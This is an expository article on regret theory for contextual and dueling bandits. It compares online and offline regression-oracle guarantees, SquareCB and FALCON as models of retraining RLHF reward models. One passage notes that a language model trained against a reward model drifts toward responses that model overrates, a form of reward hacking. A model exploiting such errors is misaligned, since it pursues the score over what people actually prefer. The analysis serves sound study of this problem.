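# Online and offline regression oracles as models of retraining a neural reward model

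## Retraining a reward model and the two guarantees used to describe it

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to a prompt. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to adjust a language model towards responses that people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In many systems, new choices keep arriving after the first round of training, so developers retrain the reward model repeatedly. Theorists who study this kind of learning usually replace the network with a regression oracle, a subroutine assumed to predict rewards with a guaranteed limit on its error. They then prove how well the surrounding algorithm performs if the guarantee holds. Two such guarantees are common, one online and one offline, and a network that meets the offline guarantee can fall far short of the online one.

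### The loop and its model of human choice

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the loop, built at Google DeepMind. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, and a rater picks between two of them. After 64 choices, the algorithm takes a gradient step on the reward model, then adjusts the language model using the updated reward model's scores. The adjusted language model writes the responses for the next 64 prompts, so the reward model's mistakes affect the data it trains on next.

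To get from scores to choices, most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

The predicted probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine the absolute level of reward. Training increases the log-probability the model assigns to the response the rater chose.

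### Bandits, duels and regret

The standard abstraction of the loop is the contextual bandit. In round $t$ a context $x_t$ arrives (here, the prompt), the learner takes one of $K$ actions (here, a response), and it observes a reward for that action only. What the other actions would have earned stays unknown, which is why the learner has to explore. Write $f^*(x,a)$ for the true reward function, the average reward of action $a$ in context $x$. Regret is the total reward lost against always taking the best action:

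$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \max_a f^*(x_t,a) - f^*(x_t,a_t) \Big).$$

The average regret per round shrinks to zero if total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but not if it grows like $T$. Papers differ in an important assumption about where the contexts come from. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) allows any sequence of contexts, even one chosen in reaction to the learner's past behaviour, while *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) assumes that contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

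Raters don't report rewards, though. They report which of two responses won, and the dueling bandit captures that. In the contextual version of Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, the learner picks two actions $a_t$ and $b_t$ and sees only the winner. A preference matrix with entries between −1 and 1 governs the outcome: $a$ beats $b$ with probability $(1 + f^*(x)[a,b])/2$. Bradley–Terry is the special case $f^*(x)[a,b] = \tanh\big((r(x,a)-r(x,b))/2\big)$. A general matrix also allows cycles, where A tends to beat B, B beats C and C beats A, and then no single response is best. Saha and Krishnamurthy therefore measure best-response regret,

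$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{q} \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[ f^*(x_t)[a,a_t] + f^*(x_t)[a,b_t] \big], \qquad a \sim q,$$

where the expectation also covers the learner's own randomness. It is the average margin by which an opponent who knew the true preferences could beat the learner's two picks. Under Bradley–Terry that opponent always plays the top-scoring response. A learner with a unique best response available then reaches zero regret only by showing that response twice, and such a duel yields no information at all.

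Nearly all the theory also assumes realizability, which means that the true function $f^*$ belongs to the class $\mathcal{F}$ being fitted, such as the set of functions a given network can represent. This is hard to believe for human preferences. Asghari and colleagues deliberately made it hard to believe in the DeepMind experiments too, by training nine-billion-parameter models on the choices of a far larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A failure of realizability is called misspecification, and it is usually measured by the smallest $\epsilon$ such that some function in $\mathcal{F}$ stays within $\epsilon$ of $f^*$ everywhere.

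### The two oracles

An online regression oracle works one example at a time. It receives an input $z_t$, which is a context with an action (or with two actions, in a duel), outputs a prediction $\hat y_t$, and only then sees the outcome $y_t$. Foster and Rakhlin require that for every sequence of inputs and outcomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ (y_t - \hat y_t)^2 - (y_t - f(z_t))^2 \Big] \le \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

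The subtracted term is the error of a comparison function from the class. The bound must hold even when that function is the best one in hindsight, and the subtraction cancels unavoidable noise. The bound $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$, called the regression regret, is useful when it grows more slowly than $T$. It can be as small as $2\log|\mathcal{F}|$ for a finite class, and is about $d\log(T/d)$ for linear functions of $d$ features. It must hold for every sequence, including those built to exploit the predictor's earlier answers. Under realizability, a bound of this kind also controls $\sum_t (\hat y_t - f^*(z_t))^2$, the squared distance between prediction and truth, summed over the points as they arrive.

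An offline regression oracle gets a finished dataset. Simchi-Levi and Xu fix a rule $p$ for choosing actions, draw $n$ contexts independently from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, draw an action for each from $p$, and record the rewards. The oracle returns a function $\hat f$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim p(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ (\hat f(x,a) - f^*(x,a))^2 \big] \le \mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{F},\delta}(n).$$

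The left side is the excess risk, the extra squared error that $\hat f$ makes compared with $f^*$ on fresh draws from the same source. The definition does not restrict how the routine finds $\hat f$, so stochastic gradient descent qualifies, and any error it leaves counts towards $\mathcal{E}$. Many papers define the offline oracle more narrowly, as an exact minimizer of squared error on the data. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) points out that this simplifies real training, where practitioners regularize and stop early to avoid minimizing that error exactly.

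Reward models train on the log loss of observed choices, not on squared error. Both definitions still work under realizability, because a regret or excess-risk bound for a strongly convex loss such as the log loss implies one for squared distance. The oracle then predicts the probability of a choice.

For a finite class $\mathcal{F}$, the two guarantees give errors of the same order. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) gives excess risk of order $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/T$ offline and total regression regret of order $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$ online, which match when the offline figure is multiplied by $T$. However, the offline guarantee covers error on draws that resemble the training data, while the online guarantee covers error on whatever data comes next.

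Qin and Zhang call the offline assumption milder because statistical learning theory supplies many more guarantees of that type and the algorithms are simpler. Offline oracles also have a computational advantage. For a general finite class, the online method that Simchi-Levi and Xu cite does work proportional to $|\mathcal{F}|$ in every round, which is impractical for anything like a neural network. Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, give the same reason for moving duels to offline oracles. However, guarantees for algorithms built on offline oracles have mostly required independent contexts. Foster and Rakhlin's SquareCB uses an online oracle and works with any contexts, while Simchi-Levi and Xu's FALCON uses an offline oracle and needs independent contexts. Both explore by inverse gap weighting,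 which picks an action less often the further its predicted reward falls below the best.

There is also a variant of the offline definition that drops the distribution altogether. Foster, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, ask only that the function fitted before round $t$ be close to the truth on the inputs already seen:

$$\sum_{s<t} \big(\hat f^{\,t}(z_s) - f^*(z_s)\big)^2 \le \beta_{\mathrm{Off}} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

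This version allows adaptively chosen inputs, unlike the excess-risk version. But its sum evaluates $\hat f^{\,t}$ only on past inputs. Online error evaluates the same $\hat f^{\,t}$ at $z_t$, which the sum does not include.

### A perfect fit that is wrong every time

Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a good response worth 1/2 and a bad one worth 0. The class $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true function and 1,000 false ones. False function $i$ matches the true one everywhere except at prompt $i$, where it assigns 0 to the good response and 1 to the bad one. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) use this construction to show how optimistic exploration can fail.

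Suppose the prompts arrive one by one, always with the good response and a noiseless reward. After 300 prompts, the truth and 700 impostors all fit the past data perfectly, so least squares could return any of them. If it always returns the impostor for the next prompt, its error on past points is zero in every round, so $\beta_{\mathrm{Off}} = 0$. But its squared error on the next point is $(0 - 1/2)^2 = 1/4$ in every round, which adds up to 250 over the 1,000 rounds.

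The excess risk stays low throughout. If prompts are drawn uniformly at random, only one in 1,000 exposes the impostor, and the excess risk on good responses is 0.00025. The damage occurs only when prompts arrive in an unfavorable order, and the online definition covers such orders.

Averaging over every function that still fits would have avoided nearly all of this error. With $k$ functions left, only one of them gets the next prompt wrong, so the average is off by $1/(2k)$, and the squared errors over the whole run add up to less than 0.17. An online oracle needs some hedge like this, but least squares has none. Foster and colleagues note that using least squares directly as an online estimator gives vacuous guarantees. Nothing in ordinary training forces a reward network towards the average of the functions that fit its data equally well.

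Real prompts and responses can arrive in such an order without anyone arranging it, because the language model trains to raise its score, which moves it towards responses that the reward model overrates. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how the optimised model then writes responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The problem may also appear in production. Reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which adds new data at each iteration, scored roughly 55–60% on later, unseen batches of static chat preferences and 50–55% on interactive ones, where chance is 50% for both. Noisy labels would also lower these scores, so they don't isolate the effect of a shifting distribution.

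### Four ways to retrain

In practice, retraining usually falls between updating the reward model after every label and training it once on a fixed dataset. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that one developer updated its models weekly and gave the new models to crowdworkers to collect the next comparisons. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reserves the term "iterative RLHF" for updates after large batches rather than after every pair. Below, an epoch is a block of rounds during which the deployed reward model stays frozen, not a pass over the training data. Retraining schedules differ in the weights they start from and the data they use.

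- *Incremental update.* Take one gradient step, or a few, on each small batch of new labels, continuing from the current weights. The DeepMind loop does this every 64 choices.
- *Refit on all data.* At the end of an epoch, go back to the initial weights and train on everything collected so far. Asghari and colleagues also ran this schedule, with a refit every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Each refit costs more than the last.
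- *Refit on the newest data only.* Go back to the initial weights, but train on the last epoch alone. The general version of FALCON does this so that its data are independent draws. Wolf and colleagues compared it with refitting on all data over four rounds, using small models and a simulated rater, and the language models trained against the all-data reward models did better.
- *Continued training.* Keep the weights from the last refit and train them further at the end of the epoch, on the new labels or on the whole store.

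"Offline" means different things in RLHF and in regression oracles. In RLHF it describes how the labels are collected. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines offline RLHF as learning from a preference dataset collected beforehand, and online RLHF as collecting more preferences adaptively. An offline oracle is a fitting routine, and an algorithm can call it many times while labels keep coming in. A method can therefore be online in one sense and offline in the other. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls its procedure "iterated online RLHF", but its final preference model was trained on all the data, which is a task for an offline oracle. The offline RLHF baseline of Asghari and colleagues collects every label with the initial language model, then fits the reward model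 by one gradient step per batch of 64, the same update rule as in their online method.

We can't infer from a retraining schedule's name which of the two guarantees it meets, if either. An incremental update predicts first and learns afterwards, as an online oracle does, but taking gradient steps does not by itself bound a network's regression regret. A refit on the newest data uses samples drawn under a single fixed rule, as the definition of excess risk requires, but it discards most of the labels. Refitting on all the data keeps the labels but pools responses from several different rules, each chosen in light of earlier data. Continued training also lets old data influence the model through the starting weights.

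## SquareCB: exploring with predictions that improve after every label

An online guarantee limits how badly a reward model predicts. To limit regret as well, we need an algorithm that decides when to act on the predictions and when to test them. SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduced in 2020, does this for any online regression oracle, and its regret bound depends on the oracle only through the regression regret $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$. So if a reward network updated after every label had small regression regret, the bound would apply to it unchanged.

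SquareCB is also used in practice. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* lists Vowpal Wabbit and Pearl as software libraries that include it, and reports that Uber, Adyen and Expedia have deployed the algorithm or its exploration rule. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) applies SquareCB's regret bound to choosing which language model should answer a prompt.

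### One round of the algorithm

Foster and Rakhlin work with losses between 0 and 1, which the learner wants to keep small. A reward $r$ scaled to that range becomes a loss of $1-r$, so here $f^*(x,a)$ stands for the true expected loss. Each round has six steps:

1. A context $x_t$ arrives.
2. The algorithm computes the oracle's predicted loss $\hat y_a$ for each of the $K$ actions, without changing the oracle's internal state.
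3. It finds the action $b$ with the lowest predicted loss.
4. It gives every other action $a$ the probability $p_a = 1/\big(K + \gamma(\hat y_a - \hat y_b)\big)$, and gives $b$ whatever probability is left.
5. It draws an action $a_t$ from these probabilities and observes the loss of that action only.
6. It updates the oracle with the context, the action and the observed loss.

Step 4 is inverse gap weighting, which Abe and Long proposed in 1999 for linear models. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly the algorithm relies on the predictions. At $\gamma = 0$ it picks uniformly at random, and as $\gamma$ grows it concentrates on $b$, the action with the lowest predicted loss. No other action has probability above $1/K$, so $b$ always has probability at least $1/K$.

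Suppose there are four candidate responses, A to D, and $\gamma = 100$.

| Response | Predicted loss | Gap to the best | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.876 (the remainder) |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/14 ≈ 0.071 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1/34 ≈ 0.029 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1/44 ≈ 0.023 |

If the predictions are right, exploring adds an expected regret of $0.071 \times 0.1 + 0.029 \times 0.3 + 0.023 \times 0.4 \approx 0.025$ in this round. SquareCB still tries responses that look bad, but less often as their predicted gap $u$ grows. Each one contributes $u/(K+\gamma u)$, which is always less than $1/\gamma$, so the total stays below $(K-1)/\gamma = 0.03$ whatever the oracle predicts.

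### Trading regret against prediction error

The predictions may of course be wrong, and the algorithm only sees the loss of the action it takes. An oracle could be badly mistaken about a response that SquareCB almost never shows. The main step in Foster and Rakhlin's proof is an inequality that covers this case. Fix one round, write $f^*_a$ for the true loss of action $a$, and let $a^*$ be the truly best action. Then

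$$\sum_a p_a \big(f^*_a - f^*_{a^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4} \sum_a p_a \big(\hat y_a - f^*_a\big)^2 .$$

The left side is the round's expected regret. The sum on the right is the expected squared error of the prediction for the action the algorithm draws. The inequality holds for any predictions and any true losses, with no assumption about the class $\mathcal{F}$.

To prove it, split the regret into the cost of exploring and the cost of prediction errors. Let $u = \hat y_{a^*} - \hat y_b$ be the predicted gap of the truly best action. The regret equals

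$$\sum_a p_a(\hat y_a - \hat y_b) \;+\; \sum_{a \ne a^*} p_a (f^*_a - \hat y_a) \;+\; (1-p_{a^*})(\hat y_{a^*} - f^*_{a^*}) \;-\; u .$$

The first sum is the regret from exploring, which is below $(K-1)/\gamma$. The next two terms are prediction errors, which we need to replace with squared errors. For any error $e$ and any $c > 0$, $e \le \frac{\gamma}{4} c e^2 + \frac{1}{\gamma c}$. Applying this to each error gives the weighted squared errors in the inequality, plus constants that add up to less than $1/(\gamma p_{a^*})$. These constants are large when the algorithm rarely plays the best action, because squared error on a rarely played action is weak evidence about that action.

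Inverse gap weighting controls this leftover. If $a^* \neq b$, then $1/p_{a^*} = K + \gamma u$, so the leftover is $K/\gamma + u$. The $-u$ at the end of the decomposition cancels the gap $u$, leaving $K/\gamma$. If $a^* = b$, then $u = 0$ and $p_{a^*} \ge 1/K$, so the leftover is again at most $K/\gamma$. Adding the exploration term gives a total below $2K/\gamma$.

In the example, suppose the oracle is right about A, B and C, but D's true loss is 0 instead of 0.6. The round's expected regret is then 0.211. On the right side of the inequality, the squared error of $0.6^2 = 0.36$ is multiplied by D's probability of 1/44 and by $\gamma/4 = 25$, which gives 0.205. Adding $2K/\gamma = 0.08$ makes 0.285, so the inequality holds. SquareCB plays D about once in 44 rounds, and each play adds 0.36 to the oracle's total squared error. If that total must stay below 14, the oracle can make this mistake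 on at most 38 plays of D, which take around 1,700 rounds.

### From one round to the regret bound

Summing the inequality over $T$ rounds bounds the expected regret by $2KT/\gamma$ plus $\gamma/4$ times the expected squared error. The oracle's guarantee concerns the actions that the algorithm actually drew, while the sum averages over the actions it might have drawn. Foster and Rakhlin close this gap with Freedman's inequality, a bound on how far a sum of random terms strays from its conditional expectation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the averaged squared error is at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + 16\log(2/\delta)$. Chance variation in the observed losses adds one more term, and the result is

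$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \frac{2KT}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + 4\gamma \log(2/\delta) + \sqrt{2T\log(2/\delta)} .$$

A larger $\gamma$ reduces the first term and increases the next two, so the best choice balances them. Foster and Rakhlin set

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{KT}{\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + \log(2/\delta)}},$$

which gives their Theorem 1:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le 4\sqrt{KT \cdot \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)} + 8\sqrt{KT \log(2/\delta)} .$$

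For a class of 1,000 functions, the regression regret can be as low as $2\log 1000 \approx 13.8$. With $K = 4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 100$ from the example then suits a run of about 44,000 rounds. The theorem limits regret over that run to about 12,600, or 0.29 per round. The four terms before rounding add up to only about 6,200, or 0.14 per round. With a hundred times as many rounds and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, both averages fall by a factor of ten.

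This choice of $\gamma$ requires knowing $T$ and a bound on the regression regret in advance. *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* (2021) instead varies $\gamma$ from round to round in its experiments.

The regret rate depends on the exploration rule. The simplest alternative, $\varepsilon$-greedy, explores with a fixed probability by picking uniformly among all actions. With the same kind of oracle, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves a regret bound for it of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)^{1/3}$, which is worse than SquareCB's whenever the regression regret grows slowly. When $\varepsilon$-greedy explores, it plays clearly bad actions as often as nearly optimal ones. Foster and Rakhlin also show that the factor $\sqrt{K}$ is close to unavoidable for any method that must work with every oracle, although it can be improved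 for particular classes such as linear functions.

### Which situations the theorem covers

Theorem 1 holds for any sequence of contexts, even one chosen by an adversary. This is useful for language models because we can treat the $K$ candidate responses as part of the context. The theorem then still applies as training changes the language model and its responses, without assuming that later responses resemble earlier ones. However, we then measure regret against the best of the $K$ candidates, so the bound does not limit the loss from a language model that never writes a good response.

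The losses are more restricted, because their average must follow one fixed function $f^*$ throughout. The theorem therefore doesn't cover raters whose standards drift over time unless the context records the change.

The theorem requires an oracle that predicts well on a sequence its own predictions help to create. SquareCB draws each action from probabilities that depend on the current predictions, and the outcome changes the next predictions. Foster and Rakhlin point out that even when contexts are independent draws, the oracle must still predict well on adaptively chosen actions. A guarantee for independent data therefore can't simply replace $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ in this proof.

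Misspecification worsens the bound by an amount proportional to $T$. If some function in $\mathcal{F}$ stays within $\epsilon$ of the truth, Foster and Rakhlin's bound on expected regret gains a term $5\epsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$, and *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives a bound of the same form. With $K = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the extra term is 0.5 per round, half the range of losses. The right $\gamma$ also levels off as $T$ grows, at $\sqrt{2K}/\epsilon$, or about 57 here, so the algorithm never stops exploring. A developer would need to know $\epsilon$ to set $\gamma$, but nobody knows $\epsilon$ for human preferences.

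### Two versions of the assumption about the oracle

Foster and Rakhlin prove Theorem 1 under either of two assumptions. Assumption 2a is the definition of an online regression oracle given earlier, which covers every sequence of outcomes, including those that no function in the class explains. Assumption 2b still allows any adaptively chosen inputs, but the outcomes must come from the true function $f^* \in \mathcal{F}$ plus noise, and it asks only that the predictions stay close to that function:

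$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\hat y_t - f^*(x_t,a_t)\big)^2 \le \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

Under realizability, 2a implies 2b with high probability, up to constants and a $\log(1/\delta)$ term. If $y$ has mean $f^*$, the expected value of $(\hat y - y)^2 - (f^* - y)^2$ is $(\hat y - f^*)^2$, because the noise cancels. The converse fails because 2b doesn't limit errors on outcomes that $f^*$ could not have produced.

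Some useful gradient methods satisfy the weaker assumption. Suppose a model computes a linear score $\langle\theta, z\rangle$ and passes it through a fixed increasing curve $\sigma$ to get a prediction between 0 and 1. Squared error is generally not convex in $\theta$ for such a model, so the standard regret proof for gradient descent does not apply. The algorithm GLMtron avoids this problem by moving $\theta$ in the direction $-(\sigma(\langle\theta,z\rangle) - y)\,z$, which leaves out the slope of the curve. Foster and Rakhlin show that it satisfies 2b with a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the number of features. If $\sigma$ is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, this is the ordinary gradient step on the log loss. So for linear scores, gradient steps on the loss that developers already use to train reward models give an acceptable oracle.

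*Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* tests SquareCB against a variant that reweights the exploration probabilities, and finds that replacing the oracle's squared loss with the logistic loss improved results more than the reweighting did.

### Exponential weights, and why refitting can fail

For a finite class, exponential weights satisfies Assumption 2a and attains the bound of $2\log|\mathcal{F}|$ mentioned earlier. It keeps a weight for every function in $\mathcal{F}$, shrinks each weight exponentially in the function's past squared error, and combines the functions' predictions according to their weights.

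The reason is easiest to see with log loss and yes-or-no labels. The algorithm starts with equal weights on all functions in $\mathcal{F}$ and predicts with their weighted average. After each label, it multiplies each function's weight by the probability that function gave to the label, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The product of the probabilities the algorithm gave to the observed labels equals the average, over functions, of the probability each one gave to the entire sequence of labels. This average is at least $1/|\mathcal{F}|$ times the best function's probability. Taking logarithms shows that the algorithm's total log loss exceeds the best function's by at most $\log|\mathcal{F}|$. The argument holds regardless of how the inputs or labels arose.

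Neither the computation nor the bound is useful for a large network. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. Even with unlimited computation, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ would be about 11 billion, far more than the number of labels anyone collects. A useful bound for networks must depend on something other than how many possible networks there are.

Refitting by least squares after every label is a possible substitute that needs no weights, but it can fail under both Assumption 2a and Assumption 2b. The earlier example with 1,000 prompts shows the failure under Assumption 2b, even with realizable, noiseless data. Under Assumption 2a, two functions are enough. In an example from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, the class contains the constants 0 and 1, and the labels alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. Whenever the two constants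 are tied, the refit picks 0, and the next label is 1. That puts the constant 1 ahead, so the refit picks 1, and the next label is 0. The refit is wrong in all $T$ rounds, while either constant would have been wrong in about half of them.

If the class instead contains every constant between 0 and 1, the least-squares fit is the running average of the labels. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) analyzes this strategy for guessing a sequence of numbers and shows that its regret grows only like $\log T$, even if an adversary chooses the numbers. Refitting works much better here because the fit is more stable. After $t$ labels, one more moves the average by at most about $1/t$, whereas in the two-function class a single label can flip the prediction from 0 to 1. Linear regression is stable in a similar way, and the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, a form of regularized least squares, achieves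 the bound for linear functions given earlier.

In general, no rule can repair the latest fit using that fit alone. For binary classification, Foster and colleagues construct classes of $N$ functions on $N$ inputs where any rule that uses only the latest fit can suffer total error of order $N$, compared with $\log N$ for a method that uses all past fits and inputs. They also show that using each fit unchanged gives total error of at most the number of distinct inputs, up to a logarithmic factor and the quality of the fit. This bound is small when the same few inputs recur, but prompts paired with newly written responses hardly ever repeat.

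Adding randomness can provide the missing stability. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) studies binary prediction with independent contexts and adaptively chosen losses. Its algorithm adds a random Gaussian perturbation for each context seen so far, then refits once per round. The regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for $N$ functions, up to logarithmic factors, and the algorithm doesn't need to list the functions. This does not make perturbed refitting a valid oracle for SquareCB, because SquareCB's actions depend on earlier predictions even when its contexts are independent. For bandits, Buzaglo and Hazan use uniform exploration and get regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

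### What a reward network would have to satisfy

Gradient steps have some of the stability that refitting lacks, since a small step can't move the weights far. But an oracle also has to correct its mistakes quickly, and a small step limits how fast it can do that. For linear functions of bounded size, online gradient descent manages both well enough to have regression regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. The regret of SquareCB then depends on the oracle as follows, leaving out constants:

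| Oracle | Regression regret | SquareCB's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, finite class | $\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert$ | $\sqrt{KT\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert}$ |
| Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth, $d$ features | $d\log(T/d)$ | $\sqrt{dKT\log(T/d)}$ |
| Online gradient descent, linear functions | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{K}\,T^{3/4}$ |
| Any predictor with steady squared error $c$ | $cT$ | $\sqrt{cK}\,T$ |

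A reward network would need to avoid the behaviour in the last row. Suppose its squared distance from the truth levels off at 0.01, a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $K = 4$, the first term of Theorem 1 is then 0.8 per round, which guarantees almost nothing. The network's error on incoming labels therefore has to keep shrinking towards zero while the responses change.

The $T^{3/4}$ rate may be the best achievable. Foster and Rakhlin show that it is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for networks with suitably bounded weights when contexts are independent and each action has its own network. They prove the matching upper bound using exponential weights over a finite set of functions that approximates the class, so the bound doesn't cover networks trained by gradient steps. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) proves online regret bounds for certain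 networks trained that way. Much work that builds on SquareCB takes the regression oracle as given, including *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026), which extends the algorithm to problems with constraints. The DeepMind loop also differs from SquareCB in that it updates in batches and learns from comparisons instead of observed losses.

The bound can hold in a particular run even if the network would predict poorly on other sequences. The version of the theorem in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* bounds expected regret by $KT/\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times the squared error on the sequence that actually occurred, averaged over the algorithm's choice of action. The worst-case assumption guarantees in advance that this error will be small. Developers could estimate the error afterwards by recording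 the network's loss on each label before training on it, then subtracting the total loss of a network fitted to the whole sequence. This estimate depends on the second network's accuracy, because if neither network comes close to raters' true preferences, a small difference between their losses is weak evidence of low regret.

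## FALCON: exploring with a model refitted at the end of each epoch

Refitting by least squares can break the online guarantee that SquareCB needs. FALCON, which Simchi-Levi and Xu introduced in 2020, avoids the problem by keeping the reward model fixed within each epoch. It reaches SquareCB's regret rate with least-squares fits, provided that contexts are drawn independently. Whether an offline oracle could achieve this rate had been an open problem since 2012.

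### One epoch of the algorithm

Number the epochs $m = 1, 2, \ldots$ and let $\tau_m$ be the last round of epoch $m$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each epoch FALCON does the following:

1. It fits $\hat f_m$ by least squares to all the contexts, actions and rewards recorded so far.
2. It sets the exploration parameter to $\gamma_m = c\sqrt{K\tau_{m-1}/\log(|\mathcal{F}|\,m\log(\tau_{m-1})/\delta)}$.
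3. In every round of the epoch, it computes the predicted rewards $\hat f_m(x_t,a)$, draws an action by inverse gap weighting with $\gamma_m$, and records the reward.

Since $\gamma_m$ grows with the square root of the number of labels, FALCON explores less as the fit improves, and it doesn't need to know $T$ in advance. With $c = 1/30$ and epochs that at most double the number of rounds so far, Simchi-Levi and Xu prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

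$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = O\Big(\sqrt{KT\log(|\mathcal{F}|\,m(T)/\delta)}\Big),$$

where $m(T)$ is the number of epochs. Up to constants and a very slowly growing term, this is $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$, the best possible rate for a general finite class.

The constants are large, however, with a leading factor of 860 in the proof. With $K = 4$, 1,000 functions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches nearly 50 million. For the same problem, SquareCB's theorem already limits regret to about 0.14 per round at $T = 200{,}000$. The constants would also make FALCON, run exactly as analyzed, explore far more than SquareCB. After 131,072 labels, $c = 1/30$ gives a $\gamma$ of about 6, while SquareCB would use about 214 for the whole run. The algorithm takes $c$ as a tuning parameter, and a developer would probably want a larger value than the theorem allows.

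### The bound in terms of excess risk

FALCON+, the general version, accepts any offline regression oracle. It fits only the data from the epoch that has just ended. If that epoch had $n$ rounds, the oracle guarantees excess risk of at most $\mathcal{E}(n)$, and FALCON+ sets $\gamma_m = \tfrac12\sqrt{K/\mathcal{E}(n)}$. The regret is then of order

$$\sqrt{K}\,\sum_{m \ge 2} (\tau_m - \tau_{m-1})\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\tau_{m-1}-\tau_{m-2})},$$

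which is usually about $T\sqrt{K\,\mathcal{E}(T)}$. Each epoch contributes its length times the square root of the error of the model deployed in it.

The regret bound depends on how accurate the oracle is. For a linear function of $d$ features, least squares gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT(d+\log T)}$. For neural networks, Simchi-Levi and Xu use a published error bound for a separate network per action, where the true reward functions have $\beta$ derivatives and the context has $d$ coordinates. The regret bound then grows like $T^{(\beta+2d)/(2\beta+2d)}$. The exponent is $3/4$ when $\beta = d$ and approaches 1 when $d$ is much larger than $\beta$. Any numerical encoding of a prompt has many coordinates, so the bound is weak for reward models unless human preferences are extremely smooth or depend on only a few coordinates.

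The proof also bounds the expected regret in each round of an epoch by $14.3\sqrt{K\mathcal{E}}$. For this bound to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 per round with four responses, the refitted model's excess risk must be at most about 0.000012, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why a frozen model is enough

Within an epoch, a frozen model and a fixed $\gamma_m$ determine the probability $p_m(a \mid x)$ of every action in every context. If the contexts are independent draws, the epoch's triples of context, action and reward are also independent draws, given everything that happened before the epoch, as an offline oracle requires. The actions still depend on earlier labels, but only through these probabilities, which were fixed before the epoch began.

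A small excess risk says that the next model is accurate on actions that $p_m$ tends to choose. Regret depends on other actions as well, in particular on what the best policy would have done. A policy $\pi$ here is any rule that assigns one action to each context. Let $R(\pi)$ be its true average reward and $\hat R(\pi)$ the average reward that the next model $\hat f_{m+1}$ predicts for it. If $\Delta(x)$ is that model's error on the action $\pi(x)$, the excess risk is at least $\mathbb{E}_x[p_m(\pi(x)\mid x)\,\Delta(x)^2]$, because $p_m$ plays $\pi(x)$ with that probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

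$$|\hat R(\pi) - R(\pi)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\;\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_m(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right]\cdot \text{excess risk}\;}.$$

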